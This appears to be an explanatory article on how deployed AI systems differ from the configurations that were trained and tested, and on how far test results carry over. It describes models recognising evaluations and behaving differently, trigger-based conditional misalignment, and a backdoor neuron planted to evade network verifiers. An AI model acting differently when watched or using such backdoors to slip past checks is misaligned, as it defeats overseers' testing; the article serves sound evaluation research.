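# Risks when the deployed AI system is not the configuration that was trained and evaluated

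## In what ways can the trained, the evaluated and the deployed system differ?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and most people use one through an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Before a company releases a model, its staff and sometimes outside testers evaluate its safety by sending the system a set of prompts and counting how often it misbehaves, for example by helping with a fraud or making up a medical fact. The scores are published under the model's name, but the system customers later use under that name can differ in many details from the one tested, and both can differ from the one the developer trained. Engineers remove parts after training, compress the model, write new instructions, change settings and add filters, mostly for good reasons. After each change, someone has to ask whether the earlier test results still describe the system in use.

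Changing one part of a system, such as the instructions given to the model, can considerably change its behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a document reporting the developer's tests of its new models, gives results for harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the API, the interface for software developers, and with no instructions before the request, the model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time. On claude.ai, the consumer site, where Anthropic's own instructions precede each conversation, the rate was 99.53%. The same trained model therefore failed on about 5.3% of requests without the instructions and 0.5% with them. The grading was strict, and many of the flagged answers about illegal drugs discouraged their use and failed only because they included procedural detail. Neither test included the extra filters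 that Anthropic adds in production, so neither figure is the rate customers would see.

A system's configuration is everything that determines its outputs: weights, adapters, prompts, decoding settings, serving software, safeguards and tools.

### What a request passes through

In a chat product, a router may choose which model answers each question. OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the system card for a model released in August 2025, describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs and explicit requests to think hard. Once a user reaches a usage limit, "mini" versions take over. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand, so the same question can later go to a different model even if the models themselves haven't changed. According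 to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers*, developers who request GPT-5 through the API get the reasoning model, whereas ChatGPT combines reasoning models, non-reasoning models and the router.

The systems can also differ in their input safeguards. A safeguard is a component outside the model, such as a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories), that blocks or reroutes requests or outputs. In Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, classifiers screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the engineering of AI models. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reported that the handling of a flagged prompt depended on where it was submitted. In Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and in the coding tool Claude Code only a separate log entry recorded the switch. The API refused the request unless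 the caller had turned on a fallback. When the testing firm Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.18% with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures.

The serving software combines a request that gets through with the system prompt, the instructions that a developer or operator places before the conversation. It formats them using a chat template, which marks where the instructions end, where the user's turn begins and where the model should start writing. The model receives the result as one string, and a template that differs from the one used in training can make it unclear who is speaking. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, lists the template as part of an endpoint (the address to which software sends its requests), along with a system prompt that the platform may add without the customer seeing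 it.

The model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. It uses its weights, usually billions of numbers adjusted during training, to compute a probability for every token that might come next. An adapter is a small set of added weights that engineers can attach or remove. The common form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. Leaving out BA detaches the adapter. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 8 (the width of the thin tables), B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. To save money, operators also often store the weights with fewer bits, which rounds them (quantization). Ferrara (2026) complains in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that developers rarely repeat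 the safety tests afterwards.

Decoding settings determine how the software turns the model's probabilities into text. Temperature, for instance, controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens, and top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together reach a given share of the probability. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

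An output safeguard may then check the answer and block it. A safeguard can also change earlier parts of the system. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes Anthropic's original plan for people who used Fable 5 to develop competing frontier models, which its terms forbade. When a classifier flagged this use, the system would have silently given worse answers, through a modified prompt, steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal signals to shift its behaviour) or a small amount of fine-tuning. After a public outcry, Anthropic changed the system card to describe a fallback to an Opus model instead, which users can see. Under the original plan, some users would have had a different prompt or even different effective weights under the same model name.

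The system may also include a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop of steps. The scaffold runs whatever tool the model calls for and sends the result back as a new request, so one task can send hundreds of requests through the whole system. *Safety Under Scaffolding* finds that safety scores from direct API use do not transfer to scaffolded deployments.

### Three configurations and how they line up

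The training configuration is the form of the model that developers updated during training, including any adapter or instruction they attached only for training. The evaluated configuration is the form that testers used in a reported test. The deployed configuration is the form that users or other software interact with.

A developer may train, evaluate and deploy several versions of a model. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at various points in training, keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and gives outside testers versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. It also deploys one set of weights under two names. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has strong filters for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has some of those filters relaxed for vetted organisations. A claim that "the model passed" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which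 version was tested and which is deployed.

| Pattern | Example | Does the test describe what users reach? |
|---|---|---|
| All three alike | A developer trains, tests and serves a model with the same prompt, settings and software | Yes |
| Trained differently, evaluated as deployed | Engineers remove a training adapter, then test, then release | Yes |
| Evaluated as trained, deployed differently | An operator rewrites the system prompt after the test | Only with a further argument |
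| All three different | Engineers remove an adapter, test the bare model, then release it with filters and tools | Only with a further argument |

The right-hand column depends on whether the evaluated and deployed configurations are the same. A test measures the system in front of the testers. If training left a bad habit in the weights, testers can find it, however odd the conditions that produced it. If a component was removed before the test and is not restored, users will never encounter it either. But if the system changes between test and release, the score belongs to a system that nobody uses. The score may still carry over, meaning that it is still justified for the untested configuration, but someone has to give the reason. The same applies to a fifth arrangement, in which developers train and deploy a model in one form and test it in another, for example without the system prompt.

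Testers still need to know how a model was trained. A model can show conditional misalignment, which is misaligned behaviour that appears only when the input resembles the training context. Testers who do not know that context may never try the prompts that reveal the fault, even if they test the system that will be deployed.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that government testers examine a fixed system that is intended to be the one deployed. Developers' own reports are more mixed in what they test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports most of its tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its refusals) on the model without system-level safeguards, because OpenAI wants the model's underlying behaviour to be good enough on its own. The production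 system adds classifiers. OpenAI ran the tests for users under 18 with the protections on. The card therefore covers at least two configurations, and readers who compare scores across its sections need to check which configuration each score comes from.

Testing a model without its filters usually seems cautious, because most filters only reduce harm, but a filter that hands the conversation to another model can make the deployed system less aligned. In June 2026, Anthropic reasoned in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because they share an underlying model. In September, Anthropic ran its behavioural audit on Fable 5.1 with classifiers and fallback switched on, and found minor regressions on several measures because the older models that took over were less aligned. The June inference was not far off, but it was based on the weights and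 did not account for routing to other models.

The mismatch is probably wider outside the laboratories. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) criticises benchmarks for studying only one access layer, which end users generally do not use. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* found that none of 13 providers had public documents that fully connect a tested version to the served one.

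### Differences that machine learning takes for granted

A gap between training and use is no sign of carelessness in itself. Some standard methods depend on one.

Dropout is an old example of a difference between the trained and the deployed system. At each training step, the software sets a random share p of the network's internal signals to zero so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. In use, every signal stays on. To keep the average level the same, the software divides the surviving signals by 1 − p during training, so a signal h becomes h/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and zero otherwise. Testers switch dropout off, as operators do, so the evaluated system matches the deployed one in this respect.

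Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, often adds a value head, an extra output that estimates how much reward is still to come. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer earns more than the estimate, and less likely if it earns less. Developers discard the value head after training. The model doesn't use it to generate text, so removing it doesn't change the model's answers.

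In the third case, the difference is in the text that the model continues. Language models learn much of what they know by predicting the next token of an existing text, and at every position they are given the true preceding tokens, even where they would have written something else. In use, a model continues from its own words, so an early mistake becomes part of the text it builds on. A test that scores predictions of existing text repeats the training condition and can miss errors that build up over a long answer. Having the model write the whole answer tests it under the condition of use.

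### Deliberate changes, accidents and two things that resemble them

Developers deliberately change systems for reasons that include cost, speed, product design and safety. The mini versions of GPT-5 save money. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly, at twice the price. Developers may add a persona to a system prompt as part of the product's design. Safety changes can tighten or loosen safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked by about 85%, because the filters were catching too many innocent questions. Results from a June test of the whole system would therefore apply to filters that Anthropic has since replaced.

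The systems can differ by accident when someone sets a wrong value or leaves a default unrecorded. On September 22, 2026, nineteen days after publishing its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, because the evaluation had been misconfigured. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) gives an unusually full account of smaller gaps of this sort. The experimenters set the temperature to 0.2 and capped answers at 768 tokens, but they left top-p and several other settings to the hosting provider's defaults and kept no record of the provider's model revision, quantization or hardware. For one of the two models, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, their software also added a directive against thinking to every system message. That model therefore had a system message even in the condition without safety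 instructions, which is why the paper labels the condition "no safety prompt". Engineers use the term training-serving skew when an accident in the pipeline makes production differ from training.

In practice, somebody knows about a deliberate change and can order a new test, while nobody knows about an accidental one until something goes wrong. Outsiders often don't know about deliberate changes either, and they wouldn't have known under the first plan for Fable 5.

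Two other things can make a deployed system do worse than its test results, even if its configuration has not changed. First, the world can change. If a new drug comes onto the market and patients ask about it, an assistant's error rate may rise because the questions are new. Second, the model may recognise a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* warns that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that goes beyond the task's own scenario, and found that it increased during some reinforcement learning for capabilities.

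Experiments can usually separate the effects of the configuration from those of the inputs. Testers can send the same prompts to two configurations, so that any difference beyond sampling noise comes from the configuration, or vary the prompts within one configuration to measure the effect of the inputs. This separation is imperfect because a system prompt or scaffold may itself contain the clue that makes a scenario look like a test. In that case, changing the configuration triggers the model's recognition of a test.

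### An invented assistant, from training to release

A hypothetical pharmacy chain builds an assistant, Juniper, to answer customers' questions about medicines. After training, the chain's testers send Juniper 2,000 questions through an internal interface, at temperature 0 and without a system prompt, and find 20 dangerous answers. The chain makes eight changes between the end of training and launch.

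| Change | Reason | Before or after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers switch off dropout and discard the value head | Only training needs them | Before |
| Engineers detach an adapter that made the model flatter users in training | Inoculation: the adapter supplied the flattery from outside, so that the kept weights would learn less of it | Before |
| The infrastructure team rounds the weights to four bits | Cost | After |
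| The product team writes a system prompt with a cheerful persona and an 80-word limit | Product design | After |
| The product team raises the temperature to 0.8 | Livelier answers | After |
| The legal team adds a classifier that answers questions about overdoses with a helpline number | Safety | After |
| Developers add a scaffold with access to stock levels and past orders | Product design | After |
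| A software update brings back an old chat template | Accident | After |

Juniper's trained, evaluated and deployed configurations all differ. The first two changes don't make the test less valid, because both the testers and the customers use the model without those parts. The other six are differences between the tested and deployed systems, so the 20 dangerous answers in the test don't show how often customers will see one. The helpline classifier probably lowers the true rate. The word limit might raise it, if shorter answers omit the warning about mixing two medicines, and the company can't know by how much without checking. If the testers send their questions again through the customers' chat window the day before launch, the new result will cover all six changes, including the old template that no one has noticed.

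## What does a test result imply about a configuration that was not tested?

Juniper's testers counted 20 dangerous answers among 2,000, a failure rate of 1%, and the pharmacy chain then made six more changes. How much the chain can still infer about its customers from the test depends on the changes and on what it wants to claim, because a change can invalidate one claim without affecting another.

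### Five kinds of claim

| Claim | Usual evidence | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do X | One clear success | Losing the means: a missing tool, a shorter answer limit, a filter that blocks the request |
| The system cannot do X | Serious attempts that failed | Gaining the means: a new tool, more room to reason, a better scaffold |
| The system does X at rate r | A count over a sample of prompts | Anything that makes some replies likelier and others less likely |
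| No tester could make the system do X | A search by skilled attackers that found nothing | A new way in, or a weak spot that has moved |
| The system never does X | A mathematical proof | Any difference between the object in the proof and the program that runs |

A single success shows that a system can do something, and after a change, one new success shows that it still can. But a change in configuration can invalidate such a claim more easily than people expect. For example, Claude Fable 5's science score fell sharply when no other model answered the questions it refused, although its weights had lost no scientific knowledge.

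A claim that a system cannot do something is only as reliable as the attempts to get the system to do it, and readers often confuse it with a claim that the system refuses. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. In three checks, CodeBot refuses to write malware, shows limited ability to exploit known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. Only the result about vulnerabilities concerns what CodeBot is able to do. It may be able to write the malware it refuses to write. In the example, CodeBot keeps learning from its users, and which results stop holding depends on what it learns. Conversations with security researchers could teach it to exploit vulnerabilities. Users who push back on refusals, many of them for legitimate reasons, could teach it to refuse less without adding any ability.

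When testers attack a system and find no failure, the number of attempts has no simple statistical meaning, because each attempt builds on the last and they are not independent samples. The result applies to the one configuration they attacked and depends on their skill, time and access. After a change, testers can replay the old attacks, but they tuned those attacks to the old configuration, and the new one may be vulnerable to different attacks.

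Some test results carry over to an untested configuration by logic alone. Suppose the chain's only change were to add a classifier that replaces some of Juniper's answers with a fixed helpline message. If the message is harmless and each customer asks one question, the new system can't fail more often than the old one on the same questions. This reasoning takes little effort and is underused, but it works only when the change does nothing except replace some replies with safe ones. Rounding the weights or rewriting the system prompt can alter every reply, so the chain needs to measure the effects of those changes.

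### What a clean test shows about the tested system

Suppose the chain tests an improved Juniper and finds no dangerous answers in 3,000 trials. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the probability of no dangerous answers in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%, which is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. For 3,000 trials, the bound is 0.1%.

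Drug-safety researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that when companies use 3/n to assign a frequency to a side effect that no trial patient had, it can look more common than it is. The rule gives the highest plausible rate given the data, and the real rate may be far lower.

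The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the cases people care about, and that somebody would have noticed a failure. Sending 300 questions ten times each is not the same as running 3,000 independent trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Testers of a language model can easily correct for missed failures if they know what share of them their grader catches. If it catches only half of the dangerous answers, the bound doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

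### From the tested configuration to a new one

For a given prompt, a configuration assigns a probability to every possible reply. Call the tested configuration's probabilities P and the new one's Q. Their total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the differences over all replies y:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The total variation distance (TV) between P and Q on a prompt is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of replies under P and Q. The dangerous replies are one such set, so the two failure rates on that prompt can differ by at most the TV. The overall failure rates can therefore differ by at most the average TV across the test prompts.

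*ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, includes a short proof that covers any score between 0 and 1, such as a grader's mark for helpfulness. Any probability that Q takes from some replies must go to others, and moving one unit of probability can change the average score by at most one. The proof doesn't depend on knowing which replies are dangerous, so it has to allow for the worst case, in which all the moved probability went from safe replies to dangerous ones.

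Nobody can list all possible replies, so engineers usually work with another measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over replies drawn from P, of the logarithm of P(y)/Q(y), and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The divergence between whole replies is therefore the sum of the expected divergences at each token:

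KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ E[KL at token t, given the tokens so far]

The expectation is over text that the tested configuration generates. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) gives a practical way to estimate this sum: sample replies from one model, compute the exact divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at every position, and add up the results. A simpler method averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for the sampled tokens alone, but it is noisier and can give a negative estimate, although the true divergence is never below zero. Both methods need the token probabilities of both models, which a customer with only chat access doesn't have.

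Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures: TV is at most √(KL/2).

The chain can now try to apply its clean test result to a changed Juniper. The tested version fails at most 0.1% of the time. Suppose that replies are 500 tokens long and that the new version diverges by 0.000001 nats per token, which is barely measurable. The divergence over a whole reply is then 0.0005 nats. Half of that is 0.00025, and the square root is about 0.016. The new version's failure rate is therefore at most 0.1% plus 1.6%, or about 1.7%, which is 17 times the limit for the tested version.

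For a 500-token reply, a divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats. Pinsker's inequality then gives a limit of 1.58, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points out that the inequality is useless from 2 nats upwards, which is 0.004 nats per token for a reply of this length. The alternative it lists, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, always gives a limit below 1, but at 5 nats it allows a difference of 99.7 percentage points. Changes of around 0.01 nats per token are ordinary. On a closely related scale, Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured 0.04 to 0.14 nats per token after rounding three small chat models to four bits.

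When the divergence is small, a refined version of Pinsker's inequality gives a tighter limit on the new failure rate. Sorting replies into "dangerous" and "safe" can't increase the divergence, so the KL limit also applies to the divergence between the two failure rates. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the formula: if the tested rate is p and the divergence is at most ε, the new rate is at most p + √(2pε) + 2ε. This formula takes into account that the tested rate was already close to zero, which the plain version doesn't use. For the first example, it gives 0.3% instead of 1.7%.

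| Divergence per token (nats) | Divergence per 500-token reply | Limit on the new failure rate, plain Pinsker | Limit, refined Pinsker | Clean replies from the new version that would support the refined limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0005 | 1.7% | 0.3% | about 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.005 | 5.1% | 1.4% | about 210 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 16% | 11% | about 26 |
| 0.01 | 5 | none | none | – |

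The last column comes from applying the calculation behind the rule of three in reverse. At 0.0001 nats per token, a tester who can run the new version needs only 26 clean replies to match the mathematical bound. The bounds are therefore useful mainly when trials are expensive, as when an expert has to grade each one, or when the system changes too often for anyone to keep testing it.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) concerns models that change frequently as they continue training after their safety training. The method penalises drift in certain internal signals from their original values. Under the paper's assumptions, if the penalty is at most ε, the average probability of refusing harmful requests stays within C√ε of its starting value. Expressing this limit as a percentage requires a value for C, which depends on several properties of the model. The Oxford article suggests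 a similar rule, under which a deployed model is evaluated again if it drifts too far from its evaluated state, but concedes that the theory for such limits is not yet mature.

### When the bound is empty

An empty bound places no limit on the failure rate, but it is not evidence that the system has become more dangerous. Suppose the new Juniper opens every answer with "Hello!", which the old one never did, and otherwise gives the same advice. The two versions never produce the same reply, so the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible value, yet the failure rate is unchanged. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a difference between distributions does not by itself establish failure, and that no general rule links a larger distance to a higher risk.

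The chain therefore has no justified figure for the new version. It would be wrong to say that the greeting made Juniper less safe, or to keep quoting 0.1%. It can get a figure by testing the new version or by finding a more specific argument, for instance that the greeting leaves the rest of the answer unchanged.

Even a tight bound covers only prompts like those in the test. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers two models that answer identically except on rare trigger inputs, where they behave completely differently. If triggers make up at most a share ε of the test prompts, the two models' results on a single test query differ by at most ε in total variation distance. With one trigger per 100,000 test prompts, a test of 3,000 prompts has about a 3% chance of containing any. Customers may send triggers far more often than testers do, so a small distance on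 test prompts doesn't limit how often customers encounter the different behaviour. Conditional misalignment can have this structure, with the training context as the trigger.

### Rare failures need a limit on ratios

The bounds so far are additive, meaning they allow the failure rate to rise by a fixed number of percentage points. That is tolerable for a failure that happens one time in ten. But for a failure that happens once in a million conversations, an allowance of 0.1 percentage points permits a rise to about one in a thousand, a thousandfold increase.

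A limit on ratios bounds a failure's probability under the new configuration in proportion to its probability under the old one. If no single reply is more than e^ε times as likely under the new configuration, then no set of replies is either. With a factor of 2, a failure that had a one in a million chance under the old configuration has at most a two in a million chance under the new one. This type of guarantee comes from differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect what a database releases. Mironov (2017) writes in *Rényi Differential Privacy* that including or excluding a person's record changes the probability of any "bad outcome" by at most a factor of e^ε. When a process has several steps, their ε values add up.

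That addition makes the guarantee very hard to obtain for long texts. Keeping a 500-token reply within a factor of 2 limits each token's contribution to ln 2/500, or about 0.0014, so no token, in any context, may gain more than 0.14% of its own probability. The ratio becomes infinite if the new configuration permits even one token that the old one excluded, as can happen with truncated sampling.

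Privacy engineers often relax the requirement by adding a small term δ, so that the new probability may be up to e^ε times the old one, plus δ. Mironov warns that the protection may then weaken gradually in a few cases or fail completely with probability δ, and we can't tell which from ε and δ alone. For an assistant, a δ of 0.001 would allow complete failure in one conversation in a thousand, which is the same problem that additive bounds have.

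Mironov's own proposal, which is in between, limits an average of the ratios raised to a power. A higher "order" α gives large ratios more weight. If the limit at order α is ε, a bad outcome with probability p in the tested configuration has probability at most (e^ε p) raised to the power (α − 1)/α in the new one. For a tested rate of 0.1% and a limit of 0.1, the new rate is at most about 0.22% at order 10 and 3.3% at order 2, so low orders are little use for rare failures.

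The same difficulty turns up in insurance and molecular physics, where researchers want to know how much a rare event's probability depends on a model's parameters. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) shows that a standard bound on the relative change in that probability grows as one over its square root. For a one-in-a-million event, that factor is 1,000, and the paper calls the bound "rather useless". Its replacement bound holds for every event above a chosen level of rarity, so analysts don't need a separate simulation for each one. This would be useful to a safety team, which can't list in advance all the ways an assistant might fail.

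### Proofs about a network and the network that runs

Even a proof, which covers every input in some region rather than a sample, may not hold for the network as a computer runs it. Researchers have proved properties of small neural networks, mostly image classifiers. The typical property is robustness, meaning that no image within a set distance of a given image receives a different label. The programs that find such proofs, called verifiers, usually treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer runs it in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 is rounded to 2²⁴. The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, or in 32-bit arithmetic if the computer does the subtraction first.

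Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such rounding errors to break a verifier's guarantees. They darkened an image until the verifier only just certified it, and used the verifier to find a nearby image on the verge of misclassification. Then they changed that image's pixels at random, by up to 0.0000002 at a time, looking for a version that rounding errors would cause the network to misclassify. They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing the network's convolution layers in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image that the verifier had ruled out. All five implementations failed at least once, and a fast one with larger rounding errors failed in half of its 64 cases.

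Jia and Rinard argue that proving slightly more than is claimed, for example by verifying robustness at a distance of 0.1 and claiming 0.09999, is not a reliable fix for rounding errors. The proof does not limit the size of these errors, and someone who controls the network can enlarge them by rescaling its internal numbers. A sound margin has to come from an analysis of the arithmetic that the deployed software performs, and switching to a faster algorithm or a shorter number format can invalidate that analysis. Jia and Rinard also suggest restricting weights and signals to a coarse grid, so that the software can round small errors away completely. Quantization then makes the guarantee easier to keep, provided that the verifier examines the quantized network.

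Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a deployed network can behave very differently from the verified one. They planted a backdoor neuron in a classifier of handwritten digits. The neuron detects the number format by computing a sum like the one above. With the same weights, one version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version, which responded to the order of additions, scored 0.11% in PyTorch on a graphics chip when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten. None of the eight verifiers they examined detected the switch in number format or the hardest of the order-based backdoors.

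These networks were deliberately sabotaged, and nobody expects ordinary training to produce one, but the changes that trigger them are ordinary. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural-network computations across different machines, lists several reasons why deployed software adds numbers in varying orders, including merging several operations into one and scheduling parallel work. Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier would have to make strong assumptions about the deployment environment, down to the precision, rounding rules and order of operations.

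### The appeal to smoothness and experience

Engineers can reasonably object that the bounds assume every change does the greatest possible harm, which real changes rarely do. Neural networks mostly respond to small disturbances with small changes in output, and teams have shipped rounded, recompiled and reconfigured models for years, usually without disaster. On this view, an empty bound mainly shows that the worst-case assumption is too pessimistic.

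The best support for this view comes from research on verified networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a certifier that explicitly relies on smoothness. The certifier computes a limit on how fast the network's scores can change as the image changes, and certifies an image if the winning class leads by more than the permitted change. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found images that broke the guarantee, but only at distances of about two millionths or less. At the distances used in practice, a search around the certified test images found no violations. The slack in the certificates was far larger than the rounding errors.

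But smoothness had protected the original networks because their rounding errors were small, which the certifier had never checked. Murray added a large constant, a million in one network, to the signals in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the next. In exact arithmetic the two steps cancel almost perfectly, so the certificates hardly changed, and the first network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding the large constant rounded away part of the signal. The search now found violations of the guarantee for 24, 204 and 370 certified test images in the three networks.

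Murray's fix is a new certifier that calculates how far rounding can move the scores and requires the top score to lead by that much more. In 32-bit arithmetic, it lost few certificates on five of six models, but the certified share fell by 27.2 percentage points on a harder photograph dataset. In 16-bit arithmetic, it certified no images, although the 16-bit networks may still work well.

An argument from smoothness therefore requires measuring both how large the change is and how strongly the behaviour in question responds to changes of that kind. *TRACE* (2026) sets out such an argument for replacing a prediction model. Its example is a medical-imaging model from Hospital A that engineers update with data from Hospital B's new scanners and then use again on Hospital A's patients. The method combines the average distance between the old and new models' outputs with an estimate of how steeply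 those outputs change with the inputs, taken from near the steepest points in the data. Choosing the right distance is harder for a language model. When Kaya applied half of the 4-bit rounding error to one chat model, the likelihood it assigned to reference text barely changed, but it complied with jailbreak prompts 5.8 percentage points less often. This change was in the safer direction, but a team measuring only likelihood would have missed a change in either direction.

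A team that relies on its experience with past changes also needs to count them. If it has made 20 comparable changes and none made the system less safe, the chance that the next one will could still be as high as 14%. That is the 95% upper confidence bound from the calculation behind the rule of three, and it assumes the changes were independent. A past change counts only if someone tested the system's safety after making it.

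## What happens when an adapter used in training is removed before release?

Before the pharmacy chain tested Juniper, its engineers detached an adapter, a removable part that had made the model flatter users during training. They had used it because training examples often teach two things at once. A collection of well-informed answers about medicines may also be full of compliments, and a model trained on it picks up both habits. The engineers could have deleted the flattering examples, but they would have had to find them all and would have lost the medical knowledge in them. Instead, they attached an adapter that already flattered, so that the rest of the model would learn less flattery from the examples.

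This works because a model learns from its errors. At each token of a training example, training raises the model's score for the correct token with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives it. If Juniper alone gives a token in a compliment a probability of 1%, the strength is 0.99. If the attached adapter raises that probability to 90%, the strength is 0.1, and training makes much smaller changes to the weights that the chain will keep.

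Developers who remove an adapter before release train one model and release another. Whether this method succeeds depends on how much of the unwanted trait stays in the adapter, and they can't find that out by testing only the model they trained.

### Security vectors and gradient routing

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, built an early version from a LoRA adapter whose parameters they called "security vectors". They trained the adapter on 100 harmful questions and answers and attached it to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small safety-trained model from Meta. They then froze the adapter, fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on up to 1,000 other harmful examples, and switched the adapter off. After ordinary fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples, the model gave answers with the worst possible harmfulness score to 55% of harmful test requests.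 When the adapter had been attached during fine-tuning, the figure was 0%.

The kept weights could still learn other things. When Zhou and colleagues mixed the harmful examples with facts about 100 invented people, the model learned all the facts. Ten further examples taught it to be an "absolutely obedient agent", and it then called itself that but still refused to explain shoplifting. The protection weakened when fine-tuning used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) five times as high as the adapter's, until the team trained a new adapter at the higher rate. The model also got slightly worse at mathematics as the number of harmful examples grew, with or without the adapter. Either the kept weights had learned something that the harmfulness tests didn't measure, or the long training had damaged them.

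A year later, *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) took a different approach, restricting where in the network each example may be learned. The example passes forward through the whole network as usual. The software then works backward to compute how to adjust each weight (the gradient), and blocks adjustments outside a chosen region. To remove a capability, engineers add extra neurons to the network, route the learning from relevant examples into them, and delete those neurons after training.

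The team tried this on a small model trained on children's stories, 20% of which mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. They wanted a model that could not write about forests. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, routing and deletion removed more of this ability than filtering out the labelled stories did. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to "absorption", in which training on the labelled stories builds forest-related features in the extra neurons. Those features also help to predict the unlabelled forest stories, so the rest of the network learns less from them. The resulting model did worse on other stories, and its performance on them fell further as more text was routed.

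### Inoculation adapters

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) turned the removable adapter into a method for keeping one trait while leaving out another. Engineers first train an adapter, B₁A₁, on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it and train a second adapter, B₂A₂, on the real training data, which show both traits. During this step, the model computes with W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, but only B₂A₂ changes. Finally, they discard the first adapter and release W + B₂A₂.

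In one experiment, Riché and colleagues wanted a model to learn to answer in French without developing emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving harmful answers about unrelated things. The training data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. To make the inoculation adapter, they had another model rewrite the answers in 5,000 ordinary chat exchanges to be grossly misaligned. The adapter's training data therefore contained no French and none of the dangerous sports advice. In a separate comparison over six setups, adapters trained on such unrelated text worked about as well as adapters trained on the same prompts as the task, so a developer could prepare one adapter and use it for several tasks.

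The experiments covered nine setups and five model families, counting Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 separately.

| Model | Trait to keep | Trait to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stating levels of confidence | Poetic style |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Citing academic sources | Emergent misalignment from bad medical advice |
| OLMo 2 32B | Technical terms | Emergent misalignment from risky financial advice |
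| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Writing in capitals |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Emergent misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
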